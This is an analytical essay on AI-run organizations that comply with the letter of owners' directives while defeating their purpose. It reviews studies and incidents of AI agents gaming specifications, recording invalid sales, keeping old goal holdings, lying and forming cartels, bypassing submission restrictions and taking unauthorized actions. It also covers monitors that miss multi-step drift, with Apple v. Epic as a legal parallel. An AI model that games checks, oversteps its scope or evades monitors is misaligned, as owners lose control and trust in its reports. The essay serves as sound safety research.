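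Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, argued that earlier estimates were biased because they mixed aid that appears in a government's budget with aid that does not. If a donor hires teachers directly, aid to education rises while the government's recorded spending on education stays the same. Anyone who assumes that all aid appears in the budget will conclude that the government diverted the money, even if it cut none of its own spending. Van de Sijpe used technical cooperation, which makes up most education and health aid, as a proxy for off-budget aid and found that it displaced little of the recipients' own spending. His results for on-budget aid were less stable.

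The aid literature supports the claim that earmarking a resource for a purpose often raises total effort on it by less than the full amount. It doesn't provide a rate that owners could apply to an AI-run firm, because the estimates range from almost no diversion to complete diversion, and in some sectors the measurement dispute affects even their direction. Aid also gives a government additional money, whereas the owners' redirect reassigns capacity the firm already has.

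Feyzioglu and colleagues conclude that a donor can learn little about the effect of its aid from the rate of return on the project it funded, because the government might have built the project anyway. Inspecting unit B has the same weakness. The owners need figures for the whole firm and an estimate of what those figures would have been without the order.

Donors have difficulty estimating what a government would have spent without their aid, for reasons that would also apply to a firm. Government revenue fluctuates a lot from year to year, so past spending is a poor guide. Several donors may fund the same sector without coordinating, and some aid never passes through the budget. Similarly, a firm's ordinary call volume may fluctuate, other orders may affect the same units, and contractors may do some of its work.

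### Trading agents that changed their goal but kept their holdings

Experiments have found another form of partial redirection, in which AI agents put new resources toward the new goal but leave existing ones serving the old one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment fund. They told each agent to maximize profit until the fund reached a stated size, then switch to minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. They also told the agent to sell its high-emission stocks after the switch.

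Arike and colleagues scored models separately on failing to put available money into low-emission stocks and on failing to sell the stocks left over from the profit phase. The second failure was consistently larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, invested almost entirely as instructed after the switch, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the profit phase had lasted. The models they tested are now several generations old.

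Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar tests on newer models, with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the final one. In one version, a newer model took over the fund after the older GPT-4o-mini had managed it for the 32 quarters of the emissions phase and ten more. Most of the newer models correctly identified profit as the current goal. They put each new quarterly budget into profitable stocks but did not sell the green stocks that GPT-4o-mini had accumulated. Only GPT-5.1 consistently shifted the whole portfolio toward profit within ten quarters.

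If an agent invests 32 quarterly budgets in one goal and the next ten in another, 76% of its portfolio still serves the first goal, assuming equal budgets and constant prices. An owner who checked only the new purchases would conclude that the agent had switched completely.

The agents' behaviour looks more like a failure to carry out the instruction than a scheme to evade it. In one run where a single model managed both phases, Qwen3-235B described two of its old stocks as "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Its instructions were to allocate the entire budget, including existing investments, to the current goal, so it breached the order rather than complying literally. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions, which would explain why they keep old holdings.

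Other results were more favourable. When Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions halfway through a run to reverse its goal, the GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately, although Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Most models also did well in a simulated emergency room, where they had to change the rule for prioritising patients. These results don't show how an AI-run firm would handle a redirect today, because newer models exist and the simulations gave the agents only two opposed goals.

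### When partial redirection is all the principal wanted

A firm accused of redirecting only in name has a reasonable defence. The owners named only unit B, so they may have wanted the rest of the firm to keep earning money. Moving every unit to record checks would have exceeded the order and might have ruined the business.

The defence is also plausible because unclear orders do cause partial redirection. Menon and colleagues tested some models with and without a line stating that the budget included stocks already held. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when the line was included, but imperfectly when it wasn't. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the imperfect behaviour could reflect either real uncertainty about the goal or a reading that happened to suit the agent's existing preferences. An observer can't tell which it is until someone clarifies the order.

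Even fungibility can be harmless. Feyzioglu and colleagues point out that tax relief financed by aid may be very valuable in countries where taxes badly distort the economy. Likewise, the owners might not mind the records office making payment calls if they had redirected unit B only because its own callers were causing the complaints.

If the firm faithfully carried out a modest order, its firm-wide totals should change by the amount redirected. In the example, payment calls should fall from 12,000 to 8,000 a day, and genuine record checks should rise from 4,000 to 8,000. Continued calls by units A and C are not evidence of evasion, because the order did not cover them. If unit B reports 4,000 new checks a day but neither total changes, the firm has either relabelled its old work or offset the redirect elsewhere. Natural fluctuation could hide a small change, but a swap of 4,000 tasks beginning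 on 2 November would be hard to explain as chance.

The owners can tell relabelling from an offset by the results of unit B's work. Relabelled calls would bring in payments and correct few balances. With an offset, unit B would correct balances but collect no payments, while the records office would start to collect money. To detect biased selection, the owners could have someone check a random sample of accounts and compare its errors with those unit B found. If the sample contained as many overcharged accounts as undercharged ones, but nearly all of B's corrections favoured the firm, B would not have been choosing accounts to help the people who complained.

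Asking the firm's agents what goal they are pursuing would be less informative. The older models that Arike and colleagues tested generally described goals that matched their conduct, but the newer ones in the 2026 study often named the right goal while leaving the old holdings in place. The instructions agents gave one another when the order arrived would be better evidence. A message assigning the records office to payment calls "because unit B now covers the checks" would show that the redirect caused the swap, but not whether the swap defeated the owners' purpose.

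## What experiments and incidents show about AI agents and AI organizations

By November 2026, nobody appeared to have run an experiment that sends an AI-run organization a typed directive and measures what it does outside the directive's fields. Some recent work covers related subjects but offers arguments rather than experiments. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), for example, proposes that a group of logistics agents should always keep an authorized way to stop dispatches into a closed region, and that reopening the region should require renewed authority. This would amount to a halt with a scope and a renewal rule.

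Tests of AI groups of any kind are still uncommon. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) looks at system cards, the documents in which AI companies report how they tested a new model, and finds only one multi-agent evaluation apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. That evaluation is a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. The available evidence therefore comes from experiments on parts of the problem and from incidents in which agents mostly broke their orders outright.

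### Agents that choose the convenient reading

Choi and colleagues gave language models a goal and then a request that conflicted with it. A model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and instructions to keep as many as possible but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" rings. Giving one ring arguably satisfies the word "some", but a person who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one.

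Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, or about 66%. It understood the request, since it identified the user's meaning every time in a separate multiple-choice test. It generally gave one object even when it had 10,000, and the object's price didn't matter either. Choi and colleagues expect a person to be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars.

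Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one. The Qwen 2.5 models usually gave more, although the larger ones gave less than the smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave more than one, but it exploited a second kind of ambiguity more often than any other model. In a card game, a rule like "A and B or C" awarded different points depending on how the player grouped the conditions. The researchers swapped the awards in half of the cases, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude scored above 50, which means it changed its reading to suit the award, but it stayed far below 100.

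A version with tax rules is harder to interpret. The models acted as tax agents and tended to choose the reading with the lower bill, but many also predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less. Llama-3.1-70B named the higher payment as the government's preference only 7% of the time. Some models reasoned that high tax rates reduce revenue. If they believed that, they misjudged the government's purpose rather than defied it. An AI-run firm could misjudge its owners' purpose in the same way.

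The ring experiment is good evidence that a model can predict what someone wants, comply with the literal request and still withhold what they want. It is weaker evidence about typed directives. The models are old, the exchanges lasted one turn, and the researchers wrote the conflicting goal into the instructions. The outcome also depended on a vague word, unlike a typed directive such as a ceiling of 3,000 calls a day.

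### Agents that satisfy the check

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested later models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Most were reasoning models that companies had trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

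Only some of the settings resemble literal compliance, and the two programming settings come closest. The model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so any program that passed them all was incorrect. In the sales setting, an agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to a colleague. A debt-collection firm that did the equivalent would be falsifying its log. In the customer-service setting, the agent was told to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured how much more often it left the link out for angry customers than for friendly ones. Leaving out the link is disobedience, though few managers would notice it.

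All the frontier models gamed their specifications at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did this most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least often. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of the earlier model's rate. In the pair with the smallest rise, the earlier model had already been trained on other reasoning models' output. The next smallest rise was 56%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because so much of the training consists of coding problems.

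Some of the rise may reflect greater competence. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, and an agent that gets stuck never reaches the point where it could cheat. When the researchers varied how long a model reasoned, all six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

These results give some reason to expect agents trained on measurable success to pay close attention to whatever their principal measures, and agents given a directive with an automatic check know exactly what is measured. But in the eight settings the agent's target was a high score, whereas the debt-collection firm's target is revenue and the check is only a limit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not test whether agents look for ways around a limit as readily as they look for ways to a score.

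How hard an agent pursues a business goal also seems to depend on its training. Anderson reports that Claude agents in Vending Bench Arena lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the agents withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. Two firms with the same directives and revenue targets might therefore behave quite differently if they run on different models.

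Evidence on the newest models is thin. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work in which the result of one stage should determine whether to continue. In one case, agents should have run two preliminary studies and skipped the main analysis if the second failed. All 13 agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, correctly reported that the second study had failed, then carried on, running between 3 and 32 analyses that the task did not require. When given explicit permission to stop, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did so, Claude Opus 5 cut its extra analyses from eight to one, and most of the others continued much as before. This was a single case, and nobody had ordered the agents to stop. It does suggest that owners should not assume an agent that reports a fact will also act on it. For example, an agent told to stop "if complaints rise above 50 a day" might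 report the rise and keep going.

### Teams compared with single agents

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with a single agent on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, the team was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based each scenario on a real enforcement action by a US agency, so that the most profitable advice was likely to harm somebody. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work on a piece of software among several programming agents. One program recommended news articles, and the other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

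Seven AI models graded the consultancy proposals, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers could count results directly, such as the share of recommended articles that contained misinformation.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics. The ethics gap across the ten consultancy scenarios was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents more often refused the job or proposed something entirely different, which gave them very high ethics scores. When the researchers excluded every refusal, the gap was 2.27 points, so about 78% of the original gap came from the proposals that agents actually wrote.

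In one scenario, a bank asked for ways to increase its lending profits and pointed out that low-income and minority customers paid the most in fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and suggested financial education instead. A team of agents proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. Some of them had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by planning compliance documents that would help the bank defend itself against regulators. This is similar to a firm filling in the fields a directive requires while ignoring the reason for them.

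### How a team loses sight of a constraint

The messages between agents suggest two explanations for the gap. The first is the division of labour. Agents with a broad role tended to raise ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections or web searches, did that job without considering anything beyond it. Agents tended not to apply constraints that nobody had written into their sub-tasks.

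The second is that objections had no effect. Some agents emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored them, left them out of later emails and carried on. A team could thus contain agents that understood the problem and still produce a proposal that did not account for it.

In one run of the news task, the brief asked a team of agents to get as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5% of the top 50 articles. In the team's documentation, the limit had become 20%. Another part of the team's code ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation, and 88% of the final recommendations contained it. A single agent on the same task kept the 5% target in its notes and ended with 20% misinformation. Both exceeded the limit, so neither complied literally. Shen and colleagues attribute the team's larger miss to its agents being unable to see one another's work.

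The same thing could happen to a directive's purpose. Suppose the owners of the debt-collection firm write that they want debtors to get fewer calls, and the agent that receives the directive passes on only what each unit needs to know. Units A and B learn their new ceilings, and the agent that assigns accounts learns that A and B have less room. That agent then defeats the directive's purpose by sending the surplus to unit C. The agent that received the directive knew the purpose, but never told the assigning agent about it or about the complaints.

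Reviewers may not help much. In another run of the news task, an agent wrote an evaluation script that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the script anyway. More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, based on a reading of the transcripts. Shen and colleagues leave remedies, such as agents that monitor the others, to future work.

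Theory supports the same conclusion. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist correction even if each of its members accepts it. An owner who has tested every agent in the firm for obedience therefore still doesn't know whether the firm as a whole will obey.

### How far the team results generalize

The gap did not appear in every case. Shen and colleagues ran the same tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the gaps on a scale from 0 to 1.

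| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The newer model nearly eliminated the gap in consultancy and sepsis treatment. In the news task, teams and single agents both behaved better, but the gap between them stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as Opus 4.1's. The two GPT models showed no clear gap, but this is not especially reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-Mini so often failed to send emails in the right format that its teams barely functioned. All five models are well behind current ones.

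The researchers generated 90 consultancies with different hierarchies, contact lists and sizes, from 3 agents to 16. These differences had only small effects on either score. The number of agents instructed to disregard ethics mattered more, so an owner probably can't fix the problem by changing the organization's structure.

The grading also has limits. To check the AI graders, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. Regardless of a proposal's tone, the raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried it out.

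| Average ethics rating (0 to 1) | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| AI graders | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Human raters | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The human raters also preferred the single agents' proposals, but by a smaller margin. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the AI graders' scores (rank correlation 0.57, where 1 means an identical order). The human raters were lay people, and only one rated each proposal, so nobody can tell how much two raters would have disagreed. The preference for single agents looks solid for Opus 4.1, but its size is less certain.

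The blog summary *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* concludes that safety tests of single agents do not show that a group of them is safe. That seems right, and it applies to directives as well. But the teams in this study never received an order to limit something they were already doing. Each team produced one proposal or program and then stopped, so it could not move the work to another unit or resume it later.

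### An AI-run shop that replaced discounts with refunds

The best example of displaced activity comes from a small shop run by an AI agent called Claudius, which gave discounts indiscriminately. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop this. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which lost the shop revenue just as discounts did. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

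An owner who checked only discounts and free items would have seen a large improvement. Like unit C, refunds and store credits were a channel that the correction did not cover.

The analogy is still loose, because Anthropic wanted better financial discipline in general and had not issued a directive with fields. The percentages are not enough to calculate a leakage ratio without the original numbers. If there were only a handful of refunds, tripling them would offset very little of an 80% fall in discounts. There was also no second shop for comparison, and refunds may have risen because sales did.

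In the debt-collection example, the firm moves calls to unit C because they earn money. The shop's agents were also supposed to earn money, but they moved towards refunds, which lost it. Perhaps they were inclined to please customers, and a refund could please a customer who couldn't have a discount. If so, to predict where activity will move, principals need to know both the organization's official goal and what its agents tend to do when nobody tells them otherwise.

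### Open violations and sequences of actions

In several well-known incidents, agents disobeyed their instructions. These cases are useful mainly as a contrast with literal compliance, because checking the agent's actions against the directive's fields would in principle catch the disobedience.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Researchers asked it to improve the training of a small language model and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions and spent about an hour getting past restrictions that should have prevented the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point.

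"Only to Slack" works like a scope field, and the model violated it. The case is also less clear because the instructions conflicted, and the model did exactly what one of them required. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. An order to reverse the posting could have removed the page, but it would not have undone what people had learned from it.

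Studies of rule-breaking under pressure describe similarly visible conduct. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) looked at agents that recommended purchases under company policies, such as a requirement to use certified suppliers. When the agents broke a policy, they openly justified it, typically as saving the company money. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) turned regulations into rules that a program can check and compared them with full records of what agents did. Agents under pressure often completed their tasks while their compliance fell sharply, and pressure from an apparent authority was the most reliable cause. Both studies measure breaches of a written rule, so an agent that moves calls to unit C would get a perfect score on the rule about units A and B.

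The most serious incidents of the summer of 2026 were also open violations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in a hacking challenge had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It had run the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took the other two. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had not anticipated conduct this severe. Because all the actions came from one hacking challenge, the rate of about 8% of runs can't be applied to firms that collect debts.

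In July, agents from OpenAI coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anderson notes that some of them gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the agents that found one another were probably already looking for a way to cheat.

These incidents are relevant to literal compliance mainly because of what OpenAI concluded from its own. Most controls on AI agents examine one action at a time and either block or allow it. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced something nobody would have approved. It now has a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it for human review. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the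 ones they missed to be minor. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, which would matter for an order that has to hold for 30 days. These findings are OpenAI's assessment of its own system.

The legal paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes six situations in which an attempt to stop an AI system could fail. In one, no single step justifies a stop, and the drift is visible only when the steps are viewed together, so no regulator has a reason to step in.

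The debt-collection firm fits this description well. Each of unit C's 5,000 decisions to call another debtor is fine on its own, so a monitor that follows one agent's session from beginning to end would show only unit C doing its job. The owners would need a monitor that covers every unit at once and is given the purpose of the throttle.

### How to test an AI-run organization directly

A direct test could simulate the debt-collection firm. Its agents would have a revenue target, three units, some spare capacity and a few hundred simulated debtors whose phones record every call. Researchers would run many copies of the firm and randomly assign each to one of four groups. Each copy's inbox would contain 400 complaints from debtors and three reports of overloaded phone lines.

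| Group | Directive | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Units A and B to 50% for 30 days | None |
| 3 | The same | Debtors should get fewer calls |
| 4 | The same | The phone lines at A and B are overloaded |

Groups 2, 3 and 4 receive identical fields and the same 60 comparisons. Moving calls to unit C defeats the purpose in group 3 but is a reasonable way to serve it in group 4. If the agents act on the purpose, leakage should be low in group 3 and high in group 4. If they care only about revenue and the fields, leakage should be about the same in both. Group 2 shows what they do when they have to work out the purpose themselves. The inbox points strongly to the complaints, but the three line reports give the agents a convenient alternative, much as the word "some" did.

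A leakage ratio of 0.4 in group 2 and 0.1 in group 3 would suggest that the agents respect a purpose once they know it but don't infer it. A ratio of 0.4 in both groups could mean that the agents disregard the purpose, or that the agent that assigns accounts never received it. The researchers could tell which by reading the agents' messages or by running another group in which every agent receives the full directive.

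Two further versions would help find the cause. In one, a single agent runs the whole firm, as in Shen and colleagues' comparison. In the other, ordinary software with no language model assigns the accounts. If the firm using ordinary software leaks as much as the others, the old load balancer is a better explanation than the agents' decisions.

The test could also check the profit model behind the earlier examples. With the invented prices used there, leakage should be 1 when handing over an account is free, 0.7 when it costs 25p and 0.4 when it costs 50p. Agents that weigh costs against revenue should roughly match these figures. If leakage hardly changes with the price, the agents are probably not weighing the two, and making transfers more expensive would help less than the model predicts.

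### Allowing for ordinary growth

The firms without a directive are included because unit C might have grown anyway. Suppose unit C rises from 2,000 calls a day to 5,000 while the throttle is in force, and the comparable units in group 1 also grow over the same period. Unit C's increase of 3,000 calls is 0.6 of the 5,000 suppressed at A and B, but some of that increase may not have leaked from them.

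| Calls a day | Before | During the 30 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit C in firms with the directive | 2,000 | 5,000 | +3,000 |
| Unit C in firms without it | 2,000 | 3,000 | +1,000 |
| Increase attributable to the directive | | | +2,000 |

The directive caused an increase of only 2,000 calls, so the leakage ratio is 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4. The correction can also raise the ratio. If calls in the comparable units had fallen by 1,000, the increase caused by the directive would be 4,000 and the ratio would be 0.8.

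The fall inside the scope needs the same treatment. The figure of 5,000 assumes that A and B would have stayed at 10,000 calls a day. If the same two units in group 1 grew to 11,000, the directive suppressed 6,000 calls, and the ratio drops to 0.33. In general, if Δ*C* is the change in activity outside the scope and Δ*S* is the change inside it,

leakage ratio = (Δ*C* with the directive − Δ*C* without it) ÷ (Δ*S* without the directive − Δ*S* with it).

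The comparable units have to belong to other firms, because a unit in the same firm may also be taking on displaced calls, and its growth would then hide part of the leak. This comparison is easy to arrange in a simulation but difficult for real owners, who have only one firm and no copy of it that never received the order.

Measuring the catch-up after a directive expires requires the same subtraction, and the count must continue until the catch-up ends. If researchers stopped counting 30 days into a 50-day catch-up, they would find only 90,000 of the 150,000 extra calls and report a rebound ratio of 0.6 instead of 1. They should also start counting before the firms learn of the directive.

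The number of runs matters because AI organizations vary widely from one run to the next. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times. Suppose unit C's daily calls have a standard deviation of 1,500 across runs. With 15 firms in each group, a measured leakage ratio of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, which is too wide to show whether stating the purpose made any difference. With 50 firms per group, the interval would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.5.

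Agents may also behave better if they realize they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models' outputs very rarely mentioned being in a test, but they regard their count as a minimum, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Adding a month of plausible invoices, complaints and staff messages would make a simulation more convincing but each of the 200 runs more expensive.

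## Whether compliance should be judged by the text or the purpose

A simulation could show how many calls a throttle pushes to unit C, but not whether the firm that moved them has complied. The firm has met the text of the directive, because units A and B passed all 60 comparisons, but not its purpose, because debtors get as many calls as before. This is a failure under the four-condition definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether the owners may treat it as a breach.

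Courts face the same choice when someone follows the words of a court order but defeats its aim. The US Supreme Court has agreed to rule on the question in a dispute between Apple and Epic Games.

### Apple's response to a 75-word order

Epic sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple took a commission, usually 15% to 30%, on digital goods sold inside apps and prohibited developers from directing customers to other ways to pay. In 2021, a federal district court in California rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that this prohibition broke the state's unfair competition law because it kept users from making an informed choice.

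The court issued an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The order is 75 words long, according to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request for Supreme Court review, which reprints the order and the later rulings. The main provision barred Apple from forbidding developers to include in their apps buttons, links or "other calls to action" that would send customers to another way to pay. It did not mention commissions.

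The injunction took effect in January 2024, after appeals. Apple stopped prohibiting developers from including links. It also introduced a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through the links and restricted their appearance and placement. Apple had considered two plans, one with tight restrictions and no commission, the other with a 27% commission and few restrictions. It adopted both the commission and the tight restrictions.

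Suppose a customer buys a $10 item and card processing costs the developer 5%. Through Apple's own system, at a 30% commission that includes processing, the developer keeps $7.00. Through a link, the developer pays Apple 27% ($2.70) and the card processor 50 cents, and keeps $6.80. The developer therefore earns less through the link even if every customer completes the purchase. Without the commission on links, the developer would keep $9.50 per sale and would earn more through links unless more than about 26% of customers abandoned the purchase. Apple believed that its 3% discount was too small for many developers to adopt links, and it had calculated how many customers would have to drop out before links stopped being worthwhile.

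If we treat the order as a typed directive, Apple lifted the prohibition listed in the order but protected the same revenue by other means that the order didn't mention.

### Contempt upheld, the ban on commissions reversed

On 30 April 2025, the district court held Apple in civil contempt for violating an injunction. The court permanently banned all commissions on linked purchases and referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation. It found that Apple had "violated the literal text" of the injunction as well as its spirit, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge To Contempt Order*. The case is therefore not purely one of literal compliance, and Apple could lose at least part of it even if judged only by the text.

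The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025. It sorted Apple's measures as follows.

| Apple's measure | What the Ninth Circuit held that it violated |
|---|---|
| "Plain buttons" with no visible shape around the text | The letter of the injunction |
| Five fixed templates for the wording of links | The letter |
| No links on pages where users buy inside the app | The spirit |
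| A warning screen before users leave the app | The spirit |
| Links that cannot log users in automatically | The spirit |
| A 27% commission | The spirit, because it was high enough to be prohibitive |

The three link restrictions listed under the spirit may also have violated the letter, since the court assumed only for the sake of argument that Apple had complied with it. The court acknowledged that the text "does not address commissions at all", but noted that "prohibit" can mean "severely hinder". On that reading, a commission that no rational developer would pay also violates the text.

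The Ninth Circuit reversed the total ban on commissions. The injunction had barred only prohibitive commissions, and because the ban was permanent, Apple could not end it by complying, which made it a punishment. The district court now has to decide what Apple may charge. Apple has proposed 5% to 15%, as Wilts (2026) reports in *Epic Games presses Apple on 'linked-out' fees*.

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on the single question of whether a court may find contempt for a violation of an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction does not address the conduct. The court scheduled argument for 11 January 2027, according to its docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026), and had not ruled by late November 2026. The US government filed a brief supporting neither party. According to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*, the government backed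 at least part of Apple's argument but considered contempt justified for some of the link restrictions, including plain buttons.

### The case for the text

Apple's central premise is fair notice. A party can't stay within a limit without knowing where it is, and Apple quotes the Supreme Court's requirement that a party have "explicit notice" of "what conduct is outlawed" before a court finds it in civil contempt. Contempt also gives one judge unusual power, because the judge whose order a party has allegedly defied identifies the offence, prosecutes it, decides it and sets the sanction.

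Apple argues that several other appeals courts judge compliance only by the text within an order's "four corners." In one of its examples, a district court blocked a government moratorium on offshore drilling, and the Interior Department promptly imposed another with the same scope and substance. The appeals court found no contempt in 2013, because the order had not forbidden a new moratorium. Epic denies that the appeals courts disagree about the standard.

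The best reply is that notice protects people who are in doubt. The Ninth Circuit requires clear and convincing evidence of contempt and excuses a party that acted on a good-faith and reasonable reading of the order. It held that Apple's reading was neither reasonable nor in good faith.

PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt* reports Apple's argument that, for over 140 years, courts could find civil contempt only if there was no "fair ground of doubt" that a party had violated an order. Atkins (2026) reports in *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* that Epic answered that there was no such doubt that Apple had deliberately tried to circumvent the injunction. A party can be certain that it is circumventing an order and still have reason to doubt that it is violating it, so the case is not settled by both sides' use of the same phrase.

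Apple also relies on the drafter's duty to be specific. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe the acts it restrains or requires "in reasonable detail", without referring the reader to another document. The court writes the order and can amend it. Apple argues that if the court left out commissions, it should have considered adding them for the future instead of penalizing Apple for the past.

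The Ninth Circuit answered that Rule 65(d) governs what an injunction must contain and does not limit what a court may consult later to interpret it. An order can also be reasonably detailed without listing every way to defeat it. In 2021, Apple did not allow linked purchases, so the court had no commission on them to regulate.

Another danger is that a judge may invent a purpose afterwards. Apple calls the spirit test a "know-it-when-you-see-it" inquiry. The worry is reasonable because the same order can have a broad or narrow purpose, depending on who describes it. A 27% commission seems harmless if the injunction was meant to let users find out about other prices, since developers can still display a link. But it plainly defeats the injunction's purpose if that was to expose Apple's commissions to competition.

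The Ninth Circuit used the narrow purpose, reasoning that the commission was so high that developers did not offer links, so users never received the information. The same purpose also helped Apple, because a commission that developers can afford takes no information away from users, and the court therefore had no basis for banning every commission. A purpose on record can thus restrain the judge as well as the party. But this reply works only if the purpose was recorded in advance, as it was here, where the district court explained its reasons in 2021, before anyone knew how Apple would respond.

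### The case for the purpose

One argument for judging compliance by purpose is that drafters cannot foresee every way around an order. The Ninth Circuit quoted another appeals court's warning that under "narrow literalism" injunctions would "spring loopholes" and the parties they protect would flood the courts with requests to close them. Under a literal reading, the drafter of the injunction against Apple would have had to anticipate invisible buttons and links that cannot log a user in.

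A defender of the text can reply that a drafter can forbid a result in general words without foreseeing the method, but such wording has not always worked. In a 2003 case that Apple describes, a decree barred a hospital from obstructing certain doctors' practice "directly or indirectly". The hospital knew that some obstetricians were steering colleagues away from those doctors, yet it left obstetricians in charge of recording which specialist each patient wanted. The appeals court reversed a contempt finding because the lower court had not identified a specific command that the hospital had violated. If judges who insist on the text also discount broad wording, drafters still have to foresee the method.

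Evaders often know a directive's purpose, which also matters in judging compliance. Apple's internal documents showed staff choosing the phrase "external website" for the warning screen because it "sounds scary". The district court found that Apple's privacy and security justifications were pretexts, and the Ninth Circuit saw no clear error in that finding. Since Apple designed the screen to deter purchases, it very likely understood that the order was meant to allow them.

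But a company can know what a judge wanted without being legally required to do it. A company that loses a lawsuit has to obey the order but may otherwise pursue its own interests, including making money for its shareholders. Apple denies that it acted in bad faith and argues that the finding of bad faith came from the court's focus on the injunction's spirit. If so, the reasoning would be circular, because choosing the most profitable option is wrongful only if the order excluded it. This defence doesn't cover the district court's conclusions that Apple had tried to mislead it and had relied on a "sham" consultants' report to justify the commission, which would be misconduct under either standard.

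The third argument for purpose is that judging by the text encourages a new evasion after each correction. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court warned that if a party were immune whenever an order had not named its scheme, it could devise a new one after each order. In its November 2026 brief, Epic predicts "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". The contempt ruling against Apple came more than 15 months after its plan took effect. At that pace, closing three gaps in sequence would take almost four years, and Apple would keep the revenue in the meantime.

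Apple replies that the order in *McComb* did cover the conduct by its terms, because it forbade any practice that violated a particular labour statute. Judging by purpose can also be slow, as the 15 months show. The district court held nine days of hearings and spent months on disputes over Apple's internal documents, much of it to establish why Apple had acted as it did. A request to add commissions to the injunction might have taken less time.

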